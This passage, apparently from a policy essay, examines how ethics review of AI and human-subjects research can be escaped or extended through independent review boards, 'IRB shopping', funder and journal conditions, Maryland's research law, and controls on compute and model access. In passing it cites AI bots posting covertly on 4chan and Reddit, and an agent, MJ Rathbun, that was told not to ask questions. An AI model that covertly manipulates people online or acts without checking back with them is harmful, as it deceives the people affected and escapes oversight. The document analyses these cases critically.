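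Cheaper tools probably add more hobbyists than they draw academics out of universities. In the model of review, hobbyists are part of the hazard outside universities, which would exist even if no project ever moved. The same tools make it easier for a student to carry on alone after a committee refuses her project, which would be displacement. Neither GPT-4chan nor MJ Rathbun is an example of that, so people are wrong to cite them as proof that review drives research underground.

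Individuals are sometimes noticed sooner than universities. 4chan users spotted Kilcher's bots within days because the bots posted so much, while the Zurich team's accounts on Reddit apparently went unnoticed for months. A careful individual who posted as slowly as the Zurich team would be much harder to catch than Kilcher was.

### Hiring a review board

A researcher with no institution can pay a commercial review board, usually called an independent IRB, to review a study. These boards don't belong to the organisations that conduct or sponsor the research. They became more common partly because the FDA once had to deal with researchers outside institutions, as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) explained. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.)

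Before 1981 the FDA's requirement for IRB review mostly covered research at institutions. That year the FDA extended it to research elsewhere, such as in a doctor's private office. Doctors with no institution could use an existing board, a board created by the study's sponsor, or a board run by another body, such as a community hospital. The FDA could insist on review because it decides whether a company may sell a drug. No American agency has similar power over someone testing a chatbot on volunteers.

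GAO found that the share of drug research reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have exaggerated the rise by disrupting hospitals and universities. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021.

Independent boards are attractive partly because they are fast. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the delay people blame on ethics review comes from how institutions run it. Members of university boards are often unpaid and have other jobs, whereas independent boards can pay members to meet several times a week.

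The former student could therefore get her persuasion study reviewed without returning to a university, though the fee might be thousands of dollars. She would have a reason to if a journal or partner wanted proof of approval, which is also why some non-profits arrange for universities to review their human research. But a board that used the usual federal criteria would not consider later misuse of her prompts, just as a university IRB would not, and it would have nothing to review in the malware study.

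### Choosing a lenient board

A researcher who pays for review can also choose who does it. Kutz (2009) told a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research* how undercover GAO investigators had tested this. They invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several that the FDA lists as posing a significant risk. The investigators sent a plan for a human trial of it to three independent review boards.

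One board approved the plan unanimously, after asking for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though it could have checked this in a public database. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

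The investigators chose these three boards because they seemed to require less paperwork than others, and lied to all of them, so one approval out of three doesn't mean that a third of independent boards are careless. But a dishonest or impatient researcher would also look for a board that seemed to require less paperwork. GAO later reported that the board that approved the device had stopped reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and then closed.

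Researchers can get a bad study approved by applying to several boards, even if each board is fairly careful. Suppose each board has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular study, independent of the others. A researcher who applies to five boards then has a 41% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵). Boards that don't know about earlier refusals can't treat the application with more suspicion.

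In 1998 the HHS Inspector General reported hearing of a few cases in which people unhappy with one institutional review board (IRB) had switched to another without telling the new board, and recommended that researchers disclose earlier reviews. The FDA considered a rule but dropped it. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) explains that most of the 55 comments came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of such "IRB shopping" and did not think it was a significant problem. Some feared that sharing information would add work and delay reviews. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not happen or was too minor to justify a rule.

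That conclusion was weaker than it sounds, because a review board cannot know that another board has already refused a study unless someone tells it. In 2006, nobody knew how common shopping was.

GAO's investigators also set up a fake board whose office was a mailbox and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. The board could legally have approved the plans without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. An unaffiliated researcher's privately funded AI study would normally meet the same conditions, so a few of her friends could call themselves a review board and approve it.

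Federal inspections are unlikely to catch many weak boards. The United States has about 2,300 boards, while OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year and the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. The FDA has since found that independent boards review about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect, according to GAO. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. As of GAO's 2023 report, neither OHRP nor the FDA had measured how well boards protect participants.

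If a university's strict review scheme let researchers use outside boards, these problems could also arise in AI research. Boards would compete for customers, and a reputation for refusing AI projects would hurt a board's business. Requiring researchers to disclose earlier refusals would help only if someone checked that they did.

### What health researchers proposed

Health researchers have already considered what to do about people whom the rules don't cover. Phones, fitness trackers and mail-order genetic tests allow patients and hobbyists to run studies that once needed a clinic. *Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices* (2020), by Mark Rothstein, John Wilbanks and colleagues, covers independent researchers, citizen scientists, patients who organise their own studies, and people who experiment on themselves. Federal research rules usually don't apply to these people because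 they have no federal funding and aren't seeking FDA approval for a product.

Rothstein and his colleagues wanted to protect participants without discouraging useful work by outsiders. They recommended education, expert advice, openness about studies, self-governance and some regulation. They also suggested that states consider laws like Maryland's, which requires research on people to follow the federal rules whoever funds it.

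If the former student ran her persuasion study somewhere with a law like Maryland's, she would need an IRB's approval even though she had left her university. The law would not cover the malware study, and might not cover MJ Rathbun. To enforce it against the student, someone would also have to find out that her study existed.

App stores can find some of these studies because researchers have to submit their apps to the store. Apple requires apps that conduct health research on people to have approval from an independent ethics board, even if no law requires it, and can ask for proof. The persuasion study needs no app, since participants could talk to the chatbot on a web page.

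Advising independent AI researchers would be easier than regulating them. A free service could have told Kilcher, who published his methods and wanted people to discuss them, how to warn forum users or remove their details from his logs. He might have ignored the advice, but many amateurs break research norms because they have never heard of them. The service would be much less useful for someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent not to ask questions.

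## Can review follow the work wherever it goes?

A university committee loses its power over a project that leaves the university, but whoever takes the project elsewhere usually still needs a grant, customers, a journal, participants or a powerful AI model. Anyone who controls one of these can withhold it unless the work goes through ethics review. Research funders, drug regulators, journals and the state of Maryland have all tried this.

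### Conditions on grants

Schroeder thinks funders are well placed to stop ethics dumping because researchers have to accept a funder's conditions to get its money. The European Commission's main attempt is the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, now called the TRUST Code after the project that wrote it. Its 23 short articles cover fairness, respect, care and honesty. Since August 2018, researchers who use an EU grant to work in a poorer country have had to follow it.

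The Commission can check this through the ethics review of proposals it wants to fund. Applicants complete a checklist of possible ethical problems, and outside experts usually examine the proposal. The experts can clear it, with or without conditions, or, very rarely, reject it. According to the Commission's guide *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), applicants planning certain work outside the EU must supply copies of the ethics approvals and confirm that the work could legally have been done in an EU country.

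This only partly stops teams from moving work abroad, because it is enough for one member state to allow the work. A study that every Dutch committee would refuse could still pass if it were legal in another EU country. The rules also allow some movement within the EU. In a presentation on Horizon Europe, the current programme, Karatzas (2022) explained that the EU won't fund research that all member states prohibit, or research in a member state that forbids it. A team can therefore use EU money for work that its own country bans, as long as it does the work somewhere that allows it.

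The review does find problems that researchers miss. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined 8,482 proposals that the EU selected for funding between 2016 and 2019. Experts attached conditions to 58% of them. In that group, applicants reported about 8,000 ethical issues and the experts found about 18,300. Work in non-EU countries was one of the two categories with the widest gap, so the experts were noticing the kind of problem the Code covers.

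But most of the fellowship and training-network conditions took effect only after the grant was signed, and Buljan and colleagues didn't study whether researchers met them. The evidence for the Code itself is even weaker. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, credits TRUST with a "significant contribution" to reducing the risk of ethics dumping, but the evidence it gives is that the Code had become mandatory. Schroeder and colleagues reported that the Code applied in more than 40 countries by September 2020, but that reflects where the grants went and doesn't show what researchers did there. Most of the main adopters that TRUST (2018) lists are funders, universities and other research organisations, and none is a large technology company.

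The Code would also not apply to the political scientist's persuasion study if she sent it to a colleague in Norway, because Norway is not a poor country. The wider EU checklist would be more useful. Horizon Europe has added artificial intelligence as a category, and the list also covers possible misuse of results, so both her study and the malware study should raise questions if the EU funded them.

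Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is a closer model for AI. Stanford HAI chooses the AI proposals it wants to fund, but releases no money until a panel of professors from fields such as philosophy, sociology and computer science has finished reviewing them. Applicants describe the risks to society and the design choices they will make to reduce them. At least two panellists read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

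In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. Bernstein and colleagues reported that the panel asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. One large-grant team was building AI tutors, and the panel worried that software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on the ones who were easiest to keep. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity and to test the system on diverse groups. The panel had less effect on a project to detect stress at work, which an employer might use to spy on staff. That team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in its papers, but this would do little to restrain an employer who bought a later version.

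Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey about the review. Of those researchers, 58% said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Some had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually keen on it. The survey also went only to people whose proposals Stanford HAI wanted to fund, so it would have missed anyone who took an idea to a company to avoid the extra paperwork. The review may well improve projects, but the survey can't show whether it displaced any.

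The scheme has lasted. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* required a one-page statement for the review from applicants seeking up to $75,000. That is enough money to make most professors cooperate, but funding conditions have little effect on projects as cheap as the persuasion and malware studies. Few other funders have pressed applicants to discuss harm. Prunkl and colleagues noted that funders' criteria tend to mention only public benefits, which gives applicants little incentive to discuss anything else.

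### Conditions on selling a product

A company that pays for its own research doesn't need a grant, but it does need permission to sell some products. Joanne Scott, a legal scholar, uses the term "territorial extension" for laws that make access to a market depend on what happened abroad. Such a law binds only those abroad who want to sell in that market. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues explain that a law fits the term only if there is a link to the territory, such as an imported drug, and officials have to judge conduct in another country to decide whether the seller has complied.

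For example, under EU Regulation 726/2004, a company that applies to the European Medicines Agency with results from a trial outside the EU must state that the trial met the ethical requirements of the EU's 2001 Directive. Under the agency's guidance, its reviewers are to check that every trial in the application followed good clinical practice.

The American rule is similar. The FDA accepts results from a foreign trial that it didn't authorise in advance only if the trial followed good clinical practice, including approval by an independent ethics committee, and the FDA can inspect the site if it needs to. In 2008 this rule replaced one that required companies to follow the Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected patients better. Critics objected to the change because the Declaration restricts the use of placebos.

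Drug companies moved trials abroad, but these rules apply there too, whoever paid for the trial. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the EU rule gave extra protection to the 23,165 patients in Africa who joined the main trials in applications from 2005 to 2011, but they acknowledge that there is very little data on the rule's global effect.

The placebo trials of Seroquel XR suggest that conditions on sales sometimes had little effect. When AstraZeneca used the trials to win Dutch approval, a parallel directive already required companies applying to national agencies to make the same ethical statement. But European law relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, which left some room for placebos, so a company could make the statement about trials that Dutch reviewers would have refused. Such conditions also depend on inspections, and the FDA inspected very few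 foreign sites.

van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Europe would approve a system for sale only if its developer had collected the data ethically, wherever the people who supplied it lived. That would add the question of consent, which the AI Act's rules on data quality leave out. The proposal could help with medical AI, where regulators already examine products before sale and a developer can't build a product without data from patients.

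It would be much less useful for the persuasion study. AstraZeneca ran its placebo trials because it had to show a regulator the results. A chatbot company can sell its product without showing anyone an experiment on political persuasion. If it did have to disclose such experiments, it could run fewer of them or report the results vaguely.

### Conditions on publishing

Journals can impose conditions on researchers whom no funder or regulator covers. Medical journals generally expect authors to say which ethics committee approved a study, and some have also changed what researchers do before a study starts. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would stop publishing trials that had not been publicly registered before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005, and between May and October of that year the number of trials on the American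 register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from about 13,000 to almost 23,000. Companies also registered their trials, because they wanted to publish in those journals.

The editors succeeded partly because they acted together, so a sponsor could not switch to another leading journal. They also asked for very little, since registering a trial takes a few hours and nobody can turn a registration down. Requiring a committee's approval is a much bigger demand.

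PNAS already expected authors to follow the Common Rule when it published Facebook's emotion experiment. But such a condition can fail if editors accept a university's statement that no review was necessary, as PNAS accepted Cornell's.

A different weakness of AI conferences is that authors can easily submit a rejected paper elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to papers after a reviewer raises an ethical concern. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers.

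Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions to the conference for ethics review. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and their reviews usually included other criticisms too. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions of these papers and confirmed 446 by reading both versions. They then compared the part that the reviewer had objected to in the two versions.

| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
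|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

*Counts are from Nishi and colleagues; the percentages follow from them.*

In 83% of cases, the authors left the work itself as it was. The changes in the other 17% included removing names from data, adding safety tests and getting IRB approval. Some of these authors might have made the changes even without a flag, since projects develop between submissions.

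Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics, so the next conference's reviewers might easily miss the problem. Of the three authors who agreed to interviews, one compared review to a "coin flip", and another thought it mostly served to filter out papers.

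Reviewers can raise trivial or mistaken concerns, so the 83% is not the share of authors who did something harmful. The study leaves out the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers with no confirmed later version. Some of their authors probably abandoned their projects, perhaps because of the flag, while others may have published in a form the search missed. Even so, a flag at one conference does not seem to follow a paper to the next.

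Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer would look at the concern without telling the paper's other reviewers. This resembles the disclosure rule for IRB applications that the FDA considered and dropped, and it would depend on authors being honest and all the main conferences taking part. Nishi and colleagues also suggest requiring an ethics check before the experiments begin as a condition for submitting the full paper. A former student who wanted an academic career would then have to get her design reviewed even if she worked at home, but someone who posted the results online under a false name would not have to.

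### A law that covers everyone

Maryland took a more direct approach in 2002 with a law that requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a study that breaks the law, and review boards must let anyone who asks see the minutes of their meetings.

In 2014 two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, tried to apply Maryland law to Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had just described experiments of its own, including one in which it told pairs of users that they were a very good match when its software considered them a poor one. Grimmelmann and Henry wrote to both companies and then to Maryland's attorney general, arguing that users in the state had been subjects of research without the informed consent or IRB review that state law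 required.

Their argument was reasonable, because Facebook had published its results in a scientific journal and could hardly deny that it was seeking general knowledge, and a study of so many users almost certainly included some Marylanders. A company could reply that the federal rules cover only research with federal money or under a federal agency, so following them requires nothing of a private firm, but the law would then have almost no effect. No court seems to have settled the question, and neither company was penalized.

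On paper, a law like this leaves fewer ways to avoid review than any other measure, because it covers companies, private donors and people working from home. Its weaknesses are its limited territory and narrow definitions. About 1.8% of Americans live in Maryland, so if the political scientist recruited 2,000 adults across the country, about 36 would come from there, and she could exclude them with one setting on a recruitment site. The law also uses the federal definitions, so it doesn't cover the malware study or ordinary product tests. China's rules on AI ethics review have a wider definition, but there is little public evidence of how officials enforce them.

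### Conditions on chips and models

Cloud companies and AI developers could also require proof of review before they supply computing power or access to a model. This requirement would apply to unaffiliated researchers in any country when they opened an account. Governments have so far focused more on very large training runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

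Such thresholds are far too high to catch most academic work. If the malware team rented eight advanced chips for a day, each doing about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it would use about 7 × 10²⁰ calculations, or one fourteen-thousandth of the EU threshold. A limit low enough to catch the team would also catch an enormous number of ordinary users.

Model providers are better placed to follow the work because they can see what customers type. They already ban some uses and could offer a less restricted model to researchers whose committee had approved a project. But someone who downloads a model can run it without the provider's knowledge, and the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun showed that a customer can divide work among several companies.

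Providers could also abuse this power. Researchers often test models to expose faults that the provider would prefer to keep quiet, and a company could use missing paperwork as an excuse to close their accounts. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent safety testers from such treatment. For the condition to be fair, an outside body would have to make the decisions.

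### What each condition can reach

The table sets these conditions against the ways out of university review. It assumes that somebody enforces them.

| Way out | Funder | Market regulator | Publisher | Law like Maryland's | Supplier of chips or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No, if the company pays | Only if it must submit the results or data | Only if it wants to publish | Yes, for research on people | No, if it has its own |
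| Another country | Yes, if the grant pays for work there | Yes, if the product needs approval at home | Yes, if the team wants to publish | Only for participants in the state | Partly, since suppliers can refuse foreign customers |
| No institution | No, if she pays | No, if she sells nothing | No, if she posts the work online | Yes, for research on people | No, if she downloads a model |
| Relabelling | Yes, if the funder reviews every project | Yes, if officials examine the work itself | Partly, since reviewers can question the label | No, if the new label is legally correct | Yes, if the condition covers every use |
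| **Work with no outside funder, product or paper** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Only if people take part and someone finds out** | **No, if the model is downloadable** |

The bottom row shows the largest gap. If the former student did the malware study alone on a downloaded model and told nobody, none of the five conditions would apply. A company that privately tested its chatbot's political arguments on users would be constrained only by the law, and could argue that it was testing a product.

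### Reviewing all research alike

Some people think academic research shouldn't be treated as a special case. Iphofen (2019), in *Ethical review should apply to non-academic research, too*, drew partly on his work for committees in Britain's National Health Service. These committees often had to decide whether a project was research, which needed ethics review, or only an audit of services, which didn't. He thought an audit could raise just as many moral questions, and that the two were treated differently mainly for administrative convenience.

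Iphofen believes that if some research deserves monitoring then all of it does, including work by technology companies, think tanks and lobbyists. He argues that the present system is unfair to academics and adds to their incentives to leave for better-paid commercial jobs. He also suspects that academic research is considerably less dangerous than the research nobody regulates. In the model of review, monitoring all research would mean applying the rules to the other 90% of the hazard as well as the universities' 10%. A researcher who left for a company in the same country would then face the same rules, so review could no longer displace work to companies there.

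The fairness argument is strong, but it doesn't show that review would make companies' research safer. Iphofen's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, and he writes as if its research decided the 2016 American election, though there is little evidence that it did. The better complaint is that the firm used people's data without their permission, which data protection law can deal with even without an ethics committee.

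Cost is a common objection, and Iphofen accepts that the health service's review system could be overwhelmed if it covered every audit. The burden would vary widely between companies. A large internet company can run 10,000 experiments on its users in a year. If five reviewers each spent an hour on every experiment, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 full-time staff, which the company could easily afford. Waiting three weeks for each decision would hurt it more. A start-up with six employees might be unable to staff the reviews or wait for the decisions. Iphofen wants monitoring to suit the form and function of the work, so ordinary product tests might get only a quick check, as they did at Facebook.

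The alternative is to make review in universities light enough that few people want to escape it.

Universal review would also make relabelling more attractive. A company now has little reason to care whether the law counts its experiment as research. If that label brought committee review and delay, the company would have a strong reason to avoid it, and might stop designing tests that looked scientific. Iphofen would prevent this by reviewing audits as well, but officials would then need another rule to exclude customer surveys and staff questionnaires. His colleague Fabian Zuleeg, of the European Policy Centre, raised the related problem that voluntary standards could put careful think tanks at a disadvantage against less reputable ones that ignored them.

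Researchers could still avoid a national law by moving their work to another country. Extending the law abroad would impose one region's rules on others, which van Kolfschooten and colleagues acknowledge as a danger of their own proposals. The EU's highest court has allowed European rules to affect airlines' carbon emissions and the treatment of animals outside Europe, but critics see such rules as a kind of imperialism and would prefer international agreements. Supporters reply that Europe is only taking responsibility for harm its own companies and customers cause. This reply is convincing when a European company runs the trial, but less so when a poorer country has decided it wants the research and Europe disagrees.

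Foreign researchers can also use approval from home as a reason to ignore local reviewers. Schroeder and colleagues report that some told Kenyan ethics committees they didn't need local approval because a committee at home had already approved the study. Local committees are often the only ones able to judge whether a study suits the community, and many are short of staff and money. Requiring approval in both places would protect participants better, but it would lengthen the wait that drives some researchers away.
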